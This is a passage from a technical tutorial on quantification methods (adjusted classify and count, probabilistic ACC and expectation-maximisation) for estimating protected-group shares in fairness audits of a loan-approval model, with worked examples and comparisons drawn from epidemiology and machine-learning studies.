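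Tasche traces the method back to Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*. The formula now carries the names of Rogan and Gladen (1978), who in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. With sensitivity $\alpha$, specificity $\beta$ and a share $\rho^*$ of positive tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is

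$$\hat\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1},$$

which becomes ACC when $\beta$ is replaced by $1-\text{FPR}$.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had given a negative result to 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Even a specificity of 97% produces about three false positives per hundred uninfected people, which outnumber the true positives when the disease is rare. A fairness audit of a small minority faces the same problem. The accuracy of the correction also depends on the validation data. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than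 the estimate itself, mostly because so few uninfected women had taken part in the validation study.

The method entered machine learning through Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. Forman, at Hewlett-Packard Labs, wanted to track quantities such as the monthly number of news articles about terrorism. He derived the correction from counts. The number of items labelled positive is the number of true positives plus the number of false positives, so

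$$\text{actual positives} = \frac{\text{labelled positives} - \text{FPR}\times\text{total}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the approved applicants this is (640 − 200) / 0.55, or 800 people. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) credits Forman's paper with the first formal definition of quantification as a machine learning task. Forman called the method "adjusted count". Tasche takes the longer name, "adjusted classify and count", from a 2008 paper by Forman.

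### Estimating the error rates

An auditor who measured the error rates on the same records that trained the classifier would underestimate them. Fabris and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. The auditor divides the labelled people in a cell into $k$ parts, trains the classifier on all parts but one, and predicts the groups of the people left out. After $k$ rounds, each leaving out a different part, every labelled person has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on their record. The auditor computes both error rates from these predictions.

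Forman recommends spreading the smaller class evenly over the parts, and used 50 parts in his experiments. The auditor then trains the final classifier on all the labelled people in the cell. This classifier differs a little from the $k$ classifiers used to estimate the error rates, but if $k$ is large they share most of their training data.

The number of labelled people in the smaller group limits how well this works. Forman tested ACC on 21 text classification tasks, using 10 to 200 positive training examples. With 10, ACC badly underestimated a true prevalence of 20%. With 200, it was competitive with his preferred method, which fits the whole distribution of classifier scores and had an average error of about two percentage points. In the bank's sample, the true positive rate among the approved is estimated from 140 people. A survey of 100 people with the same composition would provide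 only 14.

If the estimated false positive rate is one percentage point too high, the estimated prevalence falls by about $(1-\pi)/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ points. The same error in the true positive rate lowers it by about $\pi/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ points. Among the approved applicants, these drops are 1.5 and 0.4 points. When group 1 is a minority, an error in the false positive rate therefore matters more, but the auditor usually has more people from whom to estimate that rate.

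### Impossible estimates and weak classifiers

ACC returns a negative prevalence or one above 100% whenever the observed share $c$ lies outside the range from FPR to TPR. If the classifier labelled 4% of the approved applicants as 1, the estimate would be (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.55, or −1.8%. If the classifier labels 5% of one group and 60% of the other as 1, no mixture of the two groups would produce a share of 4%.

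Forman replaces a negative estimate with zero and an estimate above the maximum with the maximum. The audit can then continue, but it will report that the bank approves nobody in group 1, and the reason for the impossible value remains. If a group is rare in the cell, chance alone can push the estimate below zero. Tasche names two other causes, inaccurate error rates and a shift other than prior probability shift. Edwards and colleagues likewise warn that an impossible value may mean the validation data do not represent the study population. An auditor should therefore keep the raw value. An estimate of −1.8% in a small cell may be noise, but −20% in a cell of 4,000 people is strong evidence that the error rates are wrong for those people.

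Impossible values are more common when the classifier is weak. ACC divides by the gap between TPR and FPR, so it magnifies every error in $c$. An error of one percentage point in $c$ becomes an error of 1.8 points in the prevalence when the gap is 0.55, and 20 points when the gap is 0.05. If the two rates are equal, the classifier assigns label 1 to the same share of the cell whatever the prevalence, so $c$ contains no information about the prevalence and the formula divides by zero.

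In principle, the formula works with any classifier whose labels are related to the group, even one that does worse than chance. Forman notes that reversing the labels of a worse-than-chance classifier leads back to the same equation. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which in the audit means that TPR exceeds FPR, but the formula does not require this.

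Tasche uses this to check the assumption of prior probability shift. If it holds, every classifier with unequal rates should give the same prevalence estimate, apart from sampling error. An auditor can repeat the calculation with a second group classifier, perhaps one based on surnames instead of postcodes. If the two corrected estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the assumption is probably false. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two classifiers that use related features may be wrong in the same way.

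The auditor can also widen the gap by moving the classifier's cut-off, since the formula holds at any cut-off. In the North and South example, a cut-off of one half labels nobody as group 1, so both rates are zero and ACC fails. A cut-off of 0.3 labels every southerner as group 1. Among the approved, the rates become 0.625 and 0.281, and the classifier labels 35% of people as group 1, so ACC returns the correct 20%. The software library mlquantify includes several rules for choosing a cut-off, one of which picks the cut-off with the widest gap. Another rule, median sweep, computes an estimate at every cut-off and reports the median, and a variant leaves out cut-offs where the gap is 0.25 or less.

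### Using probabilities instead of labels

Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) corrects the PCC estimate in the same way and needs no cut-off. Fabris and colleagues attribute it to a 2010 paper by Bella and co-authors. Let $m_1$ be the average probability that the classifier gives to group 1 members in a cell, and let $m_0$ be the average that it gives to group 0 members. The average over the whole cell, which is the PCC estimate, is $\pi m_1 + (1-\pi)m_0$. Solving for the prevalence gives

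$$\hat\pi^{\,PACC} = \frac{\hat\pi^{\,PCC} - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

The auditor estimates $m_1$ and $m_0$ by cross-validation, as with the error rates.

In the North and South example, PCC lost three-fifths of the disparity. PACC recovers it as follows:

| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of group 1 members | 0.360 | 0.413 |
| Average probability of group 0 members | 0.250 | 0.311 |
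| PCC estimate | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| PACC estimate | 20% | 40% |

The disparity is again −22.1 points, although neighbourhood is still the only feature. The labelled people provide extra information about where the approved members of each group live, which PCC with one probability per neighbourhood does not use. The gaps between the averages are only 0.11 and 0.10, though, so the correction turns a one-point error in a PCC estimate into an error of nine or ten points.

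PACC does not require calibrated probabilities. Any score works if its average differs between the groups and each group's average is the same in the sample as in the deployment data. In 2005, Forman dismissed summing probabilities as a way to count positives, because calibrated probabilities lose their calibration when the class shares change. PACC addresses this objection by correcting the resulting error in the sum.

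### Several groups

With more than two groups, the two error rates become a table. Let $t_i$ be the share of people in the cell whom the classifier assigns to group $i$, let $\pi_j$ be the true prevalence of group $j$, and let $M_{ij}$ be the share of group $j$ whom the classifier assigns to group $i$. Each $t_i$ is then the sum of $M_{ij}\pi_j$ over all groups, or in matrix form

$$\mathbf{t} = M\boldsymbol{\pi}, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = M^{-1}\mathbf{t}.$$

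The solution is unique if $M$ is invertible, which means that no column of $M$ is a weighted sum of the others. With two groups, the determinant of $M$ is TPR − FPR, so $M$ is invertible if the two rates differ, which is the same condition as before.

With three groups, it is not enough for every pair of columns to differ. Suppose the classifier sorts the members of groups A, B and C like this:

| Classifier's label | Members of A | Members of B | Members of C |
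|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is the average of the other two, so a hundred members of C produce the same labels as fifty members of A and fifty of B. The labels are not enough to distinguish the two cases. This could happen with a mixed-heritage group whose surnames and addresses resemble those of two other groups.

Even when $M$ is invertible, solving $\mathbf{t} = M\boldsymbol{\pi}$ can give negative prevalences. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) instead minimises $|\mathbf{t} - M\boldsymbol{\pi}|^2$ over prevalences that are non-negative and add up to one. This always produces an answer, even when $M$ has no inverse. In that case, other prevalences may fit the labels just as well, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

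In PACC, $t_i$ is the average predicted probability of group $i$ in the cell, and $M_{ij}$ is the average predicted probability of group $i$ among members of group $j$. Fabris and colleagues note that an auditor can treat attributes such as race and sex separately or combine them into joint groups. Joint groups let the auditor see how the decisions affect, for example, Black women, but they split the labelled sample into smaller parts and add columns to $M$.

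### Why each decision cell needs its own error rates

It is tempting to save labelled data by estimating one pair of error rates from the whole auxiliary sample and using it for both cells. This can do more harm than leaving CC uncorrected. Among all 10,000 applicants, the group classifier labels 2,520 of the 3,200 members of group 1 correctly and mislabels 1,060 of the 6,800 members of group 0. Its overall rates are 0.7875 and 0.1559. Suppose the auditor knows these two numbers exactly and applies them to both cells:

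$$\hat\pi_A = \frac{0.16-0.1559}{0.6316} \approx 0.7\%, \qquad \hat\pi_D = \frac{0.49-0.1559}{0.6316} \approx 52.9\%.$$

The estimated group rates are 0.8% and 58.4%, for a disparity of −57.6 points. The correction increased the error from about 12 points with CC to about 35.

In the approved cell, the pooled rates imply that the classifier mislabels 15.6% of group 0 as group 1. It labels only 16% of the cell as group 1, so almost all of these labels appear to be false positives, and the adjusted estimate of group 1's share is close to zero. The classifier actually mislabels only 5% of the approved members of group 0.

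Applying one pair of rates to both cells also widens the estimated gap between them. The predicted shares are 33 points apart, and dividing by 0.63 gives 52 points, but the true gap is 20. The division would be right if the classifier had the same error rates in both cells, because CC would then have narrowed the gap. In the loan example, CC had already widened it.

The mistake is hard to notice because both estimates lie between 0 and 1, and their weighted average is 32%, the true prevalence among all applicants. Comparing that average with a census total would not reveal the error. Fabris and colleagues saw the same failure in experiments, where corrections from a single quantifier could be worse than CC.

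The error rates differ between the cells because the decision and the group classifier depend on related features, such as income and postcode. This can occur even if the auxiliary sample represents the applicants perfectly.

### Differential misclassification in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face this problem when they study whether an exposure, such as a drug, is linked to a disease using exposure records that contain errors. They call the misclassification nondifferential if the error rates are the same for people with and without the disease, and differential if they are not. In an audit, group membership corresponds to the exposure and the decision corresponds to the disease. The misclassification in the loan example is differential.

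Their standard correction is the matrix method. According to Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Barron introduced it in 1977 for nondifferential errors, and Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to differential ones. It treats the counts that the researcher sees as a mixture of the true counts, with a separate block of error rates for each outcome. For the loan data, the equations are

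$$\begin{pmatrix}640\\3360\\2940\\3060\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.05&0&0\\0.40&0.95&0&0\\0&0&0.85&0.25\\0&0&0.15&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}800\\3200\\2400\\3600\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand side lists the numbers of approved people labelled 1 and 0, then the numbers of denied people labelled 1 and 0. The right-hand column lists the true numbers in groups 1 and 0 in the same order. Inverting the matrix recovers the true numbers from the labelled ones. Because the matrix is block-diagonal, this is the same as applying ACC to each cell separately. The matrix has no inverse if sensitivity and specificity sum to one in either block, which is again the condition TPR = FPR.

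Epidemiologists usually compute an odds ratio next, because a case-control study fixes the numbers of ill and healthy people in advance and so cannot show how common the disease is in each exposure group. An auditor has the decisions on all applicants, so they can compute the group rates.

Nouri and colleagues apply the method to a study of sudden infant death and mothers' use of antibiotics in pregnancy. The main study relied on interviews, and medical records supplied the true values for a validation sample. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.12. The matrix method raised it to 1.26 with one pair of error rates for all mothers, and to 1.31 with separate rates for mothers of infants who had died and mothers in the control group. Pooling the error rates made little difference in this study, but it matters much more in the loan example because the two cells' error rates differ by 20 and 25 points.

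Epidemiologists have also developed an inverse matrix method, which Nouri and colleagues attribute to Marshall (1990). It uses predictive values, which are the shares of people labelled 1 and of people labelled 0 whose labels are correct. If PPV and NPV are these two shares in a cell, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \text{PPV}\cdot c + (1-\text{NPV})(1-c).$$

In simulations by Nouri and colleagues, this approach was always more precise than the matrix method. It also avoids dividing by a small number. But predictive values depend on the prevalence, so values estimated from the sample do not apply to deployment data with different group shares. In the bank's survey, 84 of the 97 approved people labelled 1 (87%) belong to group 1. Among the actual applicants, the corresponding share is 480 of 640 (75%). The contextual proxies in the previous section have the same weakness.

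The table compares all these approaches on the loan data, using the bank's survey as the auxiliary sample. The pooled rates are for the full applicant population.

| Method | Group 1 among approved | Group 1 among denied | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 40% | −22.1 |
| Survey's own prevalences | 35% | 50% | −14.6 |
| CC | 16% | 49% | −34.5 |
| ACC with separate error rates | 20% | 40% | −22.1 |
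| ACC with pooled error rates | 0.7% | 52.9% | −57.6 |
| Predictive values from the survey | 29.4% | 46.4% | −17.0 |

The example assumes prior probability shift within each cell, so it is bound to favour ACC with separate rates.

Jaenich and colleagues address a similar selection problem in search engines. They estimate each group's share of search results, for instance among candidates on a hiring platform. A search selects relevant items just as a loan model selects creditworthy applicants, so error rates from a general sample may not hold for its results. They therefore run the same search on a pool of labelled items and estimate the error rates from what it returns. They train the group classifier, the most demanding step, only once and repeat only the correction for each search.

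Jaenich and colleagues tested this on 97 searches of a collection of 6.5 million Wikipedia articles. PACC did not reliably improve on CC in the two-group tests. For the location an article covered, its average error in a measure of ranking fairness was 0.043, compared with 0.013 for CC. For the age of the topic, PACC's error was lower, at 0.019 compared with 0.025. They suspect that PACC had too few labelled articles per search to estimate the rates well. Estimating separate error rates removes a bias but leaves fewer labelled examples for each estimate, and a loan auditor with a small survey faces the same trade-off.

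### The audit step by step

The procedure of Fabris and colleagues, with ACC as the quantifier, runs as follows.

1. Take the audited model as the bank uses it.
2. Run the model on the auxiliary sample and split the labelled people into approved and denied.
3. In each cell, train a group classifier on features other than the group, and estimate its true and false positive rates by cross-validation.
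4. Split the deployment data into approved and denied, and record the size of each cell and the overall approval rate $a$.
5. Apply the approved-cell classifier to the approved applicants and the denied-cell classifier to the denied applicants. Record the share $c$ that each labels 1.
6. Compute $(c-\text{FPR})/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ in each cell with that cell's own rates. Note any result outside the range from 0 to 1, then move it to the nearest end.
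7. Smooth each estimate towards the prevalence $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ in the matching cell of the auxiliary sample. For a deployment cell of $n$ people, the smoothed estimate is

$$\tilde\pi = \frac{n\,\hat\pi + \pi_{\text{aux}}}{n+1}.$$

8. Put the two smoothed prevalences and $a$ into Bayes' rule to obtain the group rates, and subtract group 0's rate from group 1's.

If the approved cell held only ten people and the raw estimate were zero, smoothing would give 3.2%. Smoothing does not correct an estimate that is wrong because the error rates are inaccurate.

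For PACC, the auditor replaces the labels in steps 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities. If a cell has too few labelled people to train a classifier, the auditor can train a single classifier on the whole sample, as Jaenich and colleagues do, and still estimate its error rates separately in each cell. The formula holds for any classifier, as long as the error rates used are those for the people in that cell.

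Separate quantifiers also need more maintenance. When the bank updates its loan model, some people move from one cell to the other and the error rates in both can change, so the auditor has to start again from step 2. The auditor can still reuse the survey by running the new model on the same labelled people.

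## Estimating group shares by expectation-maximisation

ACC reduces each decision cell to a single number, the share of people whom the group classifier labels 1. Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead uses the classifier's probability that each person belongs to group 1. It is a maximum likelihood method that finds the prevalence that makes the cell's records most probable. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) devised the procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and quantification researchers often call it SLD after them.

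Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recall that the problem arose with satellite images. They wanted to classify each pixel as forest, road, farmland or one of eight other kinds of land, but a model trained on one map suited the next one badly because the shares of each kind differed. They were trying to correct the individual probabilities, and the prevalence estimate was a by-product. (The corrected probabilities carry a privacy risk, which a later section covers.)

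### The likelihood of a prevalence

Take one decision cell with $n$ people in the deployment data. Let $\pi$ be its unknown prevalence, and let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the frequency of features $x$ within group 1 and group 0. A person drawn from the cell has features $x_i$ with probability $\pi f_1(x_i) + (1-\pi) f_0(x_i)$. If the people are independent draws, the likelihood of the whole cell is the product

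$$L(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[\pi f_1(x_i) + (1-\pi) f_0(x_i)\big].$$

The auditor does not know $f_1$ and $f_0$, and they are hard to estimate when there are many features. But under prior probability shift they are the same in the auxiliary sample, so Bayes' rule can express them through the group classifier. Let $\pi_0$ be the prevalence in the matching cell of the auxiliary sample, let $p_i$ be the classifier's probability that person $i$ belongs to group 1, calibrated for that cell of the sample, and let $g(x)$ be the overall frequency of $x$ there. Then

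$$f_1(x_i) = \frac{p_i\, g(x_i)}{\pi_0}, \qquad f_0(x_i) = \frac{(1-p_i)\, g(x_i)}{1-\pi_0}.$$

The factor $g(x_i)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so it has no effect on where the maximum lies. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left[\pi\,\frac{p_i}{\pi_0} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{1-p_i}{1-\pi_0}\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The auditor can compute this from the probabilities $p_i$ and the auxiliary prevalence $\pi_0$ alone.

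### The two steps

If the auditor knew everyone's group, the best estimate of $\pi$ would be the share of people in group 1. EM replaces each person's unknown group with a probability, then alternately updates these probabilities and the estimate of $\pi$, starting from $\pi^{(0)} = \pi_0$.

The expectation step updates each person's probability to suit the current estimate of the prevalence. It multiplies the probability of group 1 by the ratio of the current prevalence to the auxiliary one, does the same for group 0, and rescales the two results so that they add up to one:

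$$p_i^{(t)} = \frac{\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_0}\, p_i}{\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_0}\, p_i + \dfrac{1-\pi^{(t)}}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-p_i)}.$$

The maximisation step averages the updated probabilities to get a new prevalence:

$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{(t)}.$$

The average comes from the likelihood the auditor would have if the groups were known. If $s_i$ is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, the part of that log-likelihood that involves $\pi$ is $\sum_i [s_i \log \pi + (1-s_i)\log(1-\pi)]$. The mean of the $s_i$ maximises it. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that, because $s_i$ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it equals 1, which the expectation step supplies. No round of the two steps can lower the likelihood of the observed data.

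### One cell by hand

Suppose the auxiliary prevalence in a cell is 50% and the group classifier gives only two scores, high and low. In group 1, 80% of people score high, compared with 20% in group 0. In the auxiliary sample, then, someone with a high score belongs to group 1 with probability 0.8, and someone with a low score with probability 0.2. In the deployment data, 32% of records score high.

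The first expectation step changes nothing, because the current prevalence equals the auxiliary one. The average is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392. In the next round the two ratios are 0.392/0.5 = 0.784 and 0.608/0.5 = 1.216, so the probability for a high score becomes

$$\frac{0.784\times 0.8}{0.784\times 0.8 + 1.216\times 0.2} = 0.721.$$

The same calculation for a low score gives 0.139, and the new average is 0.325. The estimates continue to fall:

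| Prevalence at start of round | Probability, high score | Probability, low score | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| 0.392 | 0.721 | 0.139 | 0.325 |
| 0.325 | 0.658 | 0.107 | 0.284 |
| 0.284 | 0.613 | 0.090 | 0.257 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.200 |

At 0.200 the average of the updated probabilities equals the prevalence that produced them, and EM stops.

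The first update, 0.392, is the PCC estimate, because it averages the classifier's original probabilities. Later rounds adjust those probabilities to a population in which group 1 is rarer. With the bank's survey, EM's first round likewise gives the earlier estimates from predictive values, 29.4% and 46.4%. Further rounds bring them to the true values, 20% and 40%.

ACC gives the same answer in the two-score cell, because (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) is also 0.20. With only two scores, the deployment data amount to one number, the 32% who score high, and both methods find the prevalence that produces it.

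### Why there is only one maximum

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might settle on a local maximum of the likelihood, although this never happened in their simulations. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) showed in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that any local maximum is also a global maximum. This is because $\ell(\pi)$ is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of $\pi$. Each logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so their sum is concave too.

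With two groups, the second derivative also shows when the peak is unique. If $m_i(\pi)$ is the expression in the square brackets for person $i$, then

$$\ell''(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_i(\pi)^2}\left[\frac{p_i-\pi_0}{\pi_0(1-\pi_0)}\right]^2.$$

This is negative as long as at least one person's probability differs from $\pi_0$. If everyone's probability equals $\pi_0$, the likelihood is flat and the data contain no information about the prevalence, just as ACC fails when TPR equals FPR.

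For several groups, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that, given unlimited data, the true prevalences uniquely maximise the likelihood if the classifier is calibrated and the matrix of average probabilities used in PACC is invertible. The matrix is not invertible in the earlier example with groups A, B and C, where several sets of prevalences fit equally well and EM's answer depends on its starting point.

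The starting point also matters if it is exactly 0 or 1, because every updated probability is then also 0 or 1 and EM never changes the estimate. Saerens and Decaestecker mention this problem, which an auditor avoids by starting from the auxiliary prevalence.

EM cannot return a prevalence below 0% or above 100%. This is convenient, but it hides the warning that an out-of-range estimate would provide. If only 15% of the records in the example scored high, ACC would give −8.3%, while EM would approach zero. It therefore makes sense to compute the raw ACC estimate as well.

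### When to stop

In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) stop iterating when the estimated prevalence changes by less than 0.000001 between rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The example above meets the first condition after about 36 rounds.

Near the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error by about

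$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $p$ now stands for the updated probabilities. This factor is 0.74 in the example, so each round removes about a quarter of the error. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation, where the classifier was right about nine times in ten. Here, five rounds would leave the estimate at 0.240.

EM converges more slowly when the classifier is weak, so a loose stopping rule leaves a larger error. Among the approved applicants in the North and South example, where the only feature is the neighbourhood, each round removes only 8% of the remaining error. An auditor who stopped when the estimate changed by less than 0.001 in a round would be about 1.1 percentage points short of the value EM converges to.

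Because the log-likelihood is concave, the auditor can also use any standard optimiser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that EM and gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the likelihood uphill, gave similar results, but EM converged faster.

### What finer scores add

EM differs from ACC once the classifier gives more than two scores. Suppose that each score in the example splits in two:

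| Score | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | Probability in auxiliary sample | Share of deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 5% | 0.91 | 14% |
| Fairly high | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 18% |
| Fairly low | 15% | 30% | 0.33 | 27% |
| Very low | 5% | 50% | 0.09 | 41% |

With a cut-off of one half, 32% of records still score above it and ACC still estimates 20%. ACC counts very high and fairly high scores the same, although very high scores are ten times as common in group 1 as in group 0 and fairly high scores are only twice as common. EM uses this difference in its estimate. All three methods would give 20% in an infinitely large cell. In a cell of 4,000 people, if the auditor knows the score distributions exactly, the standard error is 1.23 percentage points for ACC, 1.13 for PACC and 1.08 for EM, so ACC would need about 30% more people to match EM's standard error.

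Garg and colleagues found that this loss of information explains why EM often does better. They compared EM with ACC, which they call Black Box Shift Estimation, on simulated data and two image datasets. EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. EM's advantage disappeared when they gave it only the information ACC uses, replacing each person's probability with the share of the relevant class among auxiliary records with the same predicted label. In another simulation, they sorted the correct probabilities into bins and gave EM the average of each bin. The error fell as the number of bins rose.

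In that last test, Garg and colleagues had the correct probabilities. An auditor has to estimate them, and with a fixed number of labelled people, using more bins leaves fewer people in each and makes the estimates noisier. An auditor with 140 labelled members of group 1 may not be able to tell a probability of 0.67 from one of 0.75.

### When the probabilities are wrong

EM takes the classifier's probabilities at face value. Return to the two-score cell, and suppose the classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 where 0.8 and 0.2 are right. With an auxiliary prevalence of 50%, these probabilities imply that a high score occurs in 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. EM then looks for the prevalence at which 32% of records would score high:

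$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.32, \qquad \pi = 0.275.$$

The estimate is 7.5 points too high. More deployment data would not reduce the error. If this happened to the approved applicants in the loan example and the estimate for the denied applicants stayed at 40%, the estimated disparity would be −13.2 points instead of −22.1. ACC would still give 20%, because it uses only the labels, which have not changed, and error rates measured on labelled people.

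Garg and colleagues derived a formula for the error in a case like this one, with two symmetrical scores and a balanced auxiliary sample. Let $h$ be the correct probability for a high score and $q$ the probability that the classifier gives. Expressed as an error in the prevalence, the formula is

$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{(q-h)(1-2\pi)}{2q-1}.$$

The error grows with the miscalibration, $q-h$, and with the distance between the true prevalence and the auxiliary prevalence of 50%. If the shares had not changed, this kind of miscalibration would cause no error.

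An overconfident classifier, with $q$ above $h$, leaves the estimate too close to the auxiliary prevalence, and an underconfident one moves it too far away. With 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, EM would converge to 5%. Saerens and Decaestecker mention Caelen's finding that EM sometimes adjusts too much, and they wonder whether stopping early would help. In this example the estimate would fall from 43% through 20% to 5%, but the auditor could not tell from the unlabelled data when to stop.

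EM's output does not reveal the problem, because at 27.5% the average of the updated probabilities equals the estimated prevalence, as it does at the correct answer. Esuli and colleagues show that this agreement is necessary for calibration on the deployment data but does not guarantee it.

Calibration has to hold within each decision cell, not only across the whole auxiliary sample. In the North and South example, the probabilities of 16% and 48% are calibrated only for all applicants together. If the auditor runs EM on each cell with these probabilities, starting from the overall prevalence of 32%, the estimated share of group 1 is 0% among the approved and 59% among the denied. The estimated disparity is then −62 points, against −8.8 for PCC and a true value of −22.1. A raw ACC estimate of about −9% among the approved would have alerted the auditor to the problem. As with ACC, the remedy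 is a separate classifier, or at least a separate calibration, for each cell.

Garg and colleagues show that, with more than two groups, EM can converge to the wrong answer even if each group's probability is calibrated separately. EM requires that, among all people who receive the same full set of probabilities, the groups occur in those proportions.

### Recalibrating before EM

An auditor can correct miscalibrated probabilities using labelled people whose records did not train the classifier. The usual method for two groups is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. It replaces the log-odds of the original probability $p$, $z = \log[p/(1-p)]$, with $\alpha z + \beta$, using the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the labelled people's true groups most likely. In the overconfident example, $\alpha = 0.63$ and $\beta = 0$ turn 0.9 and 0.1 back into 0.8 and 0.2.

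Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, has only the multiplier $\alpha$, so it can make a classifier more or less confident but cannot correct one that favours a group throughout. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left such a bias, and got better results by adding a constant for each class. They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two groups, it is the same as Platt scaling.

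Saerens and colleagues set $\pi_0$ to the observed share of group 1 in the labelled data. Alexandari and colleagues instead set it to the average recalibrated probability over the held-out labelled people, and prove that only this choice keeps the EM estimate at its starting value when the population has not changed.

To see the difference, suppose that a classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 where 0.8 and 0.2 are correct, and that prevalence is 50% in both the auxiliary sample and the deployment data. With $\pi_0 = 0.5$, EM converges to 81%. If $\pi_0$ is instead set to 0.6, the average predicted probability in the auxiliary sample, EM stays at 60%. This estimate is still ten points too high, but it correctly shows no change in prevalence. Fitting $\beta$ would remove the remaining error.

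Alexandari and colleagues tested these ideas on image data by changing the class shares and estimating the ratio of new shares to old. The table gives the median squared error for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, under the most extreme shift and with 8,000 labelled images for calibration.

| Method | No recalibration | Bias-corrected recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.0080 | 0.0002 |
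| PACC | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

EM was much worse than PACC without recalibration and much better with it. PACC hardly changed, because it does not need calibrated scores.

A test on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy is closer to the situation of an auditor with a small survey. The classifier assigned each scan to one of five grades, and the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%. With 500 labelled scans, recalibration, which fits extra parameters, raised EM's error from 0.35 to 0.40. With 1,000 scans, it reduced the error from 0.30 to 0.25. EM had a lower error than PACC in all four cases.

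In an audit, the steps for each decision cell are as follows.

1. Use cross-validation to obtain a probability for every labelled person.
2. Fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to these probabilities and the true groups, and recalibrate.
3. Average the recalibrated probabilities to get $\pi_0$.
4. Apply the final classifier and the same recalibration to the deployment data in the matching cell.
5. Alternate the expectation and maximisation steps until the prevalence settles.

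The smoothing and Bayes' rule then proceed as with ACC.

### How well EM estimates prevalence

Saerens and colleagues were the first to compare EM with ACC, which they call the confusion matrix method. They trained a neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and ACC 18.1%. When it was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and ACC 80.9%. Both methods erred towards the training share of 50%, which is the pattern that overconfidence produces in EM.

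This comparison was unfair to ACC because Saerens and colleagues measured its error rates on the training cases, which makes the correction too small. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer on two and ACC on the third. In another experiment, cutting the number of training cases from 1,000 to 100 made EM's estimates somewhat worse. Cutting the number of unlabelled cases by the same factor made little difference. That is encouraging for an auditor with a small cell, but labelled cases are usually scarcer than unlabelled ones.

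They also proposed a likelihood ratio test of whether the prevalence has changed. If it has not, twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the EM estimate and at $\pi_0$ follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for two groups. In the two-score cell, 100 records would give a value of 13.3, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test is reliable only if the probabilities are well calibrated, because miscalibration can also produce a large value.

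Esuli and colleagues ran a much larger study because EM had not measurably helped in some of their earlier work. Each run used 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled Reuters news stories, with class shares drawn at random. The two-class experiments alone included 129,500 runs. The table gives the average error in the estimated shares, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Two-class classifiers | CC | EM | Change in error |
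|---|---|---|---|
| With Platt scaling | 0.009 | 0.005 | −43.5% |
| Without it | 0.046 | 0.079 | +72.7% |

Logistic regression had a reputation for good calibration, but Esuli and colleagues found that EM more than doubled its error without recalibration. With recalibration, EM reduced the error by 78%. An auditor should therefore recalibrate even a classifier that seems well calibrated.

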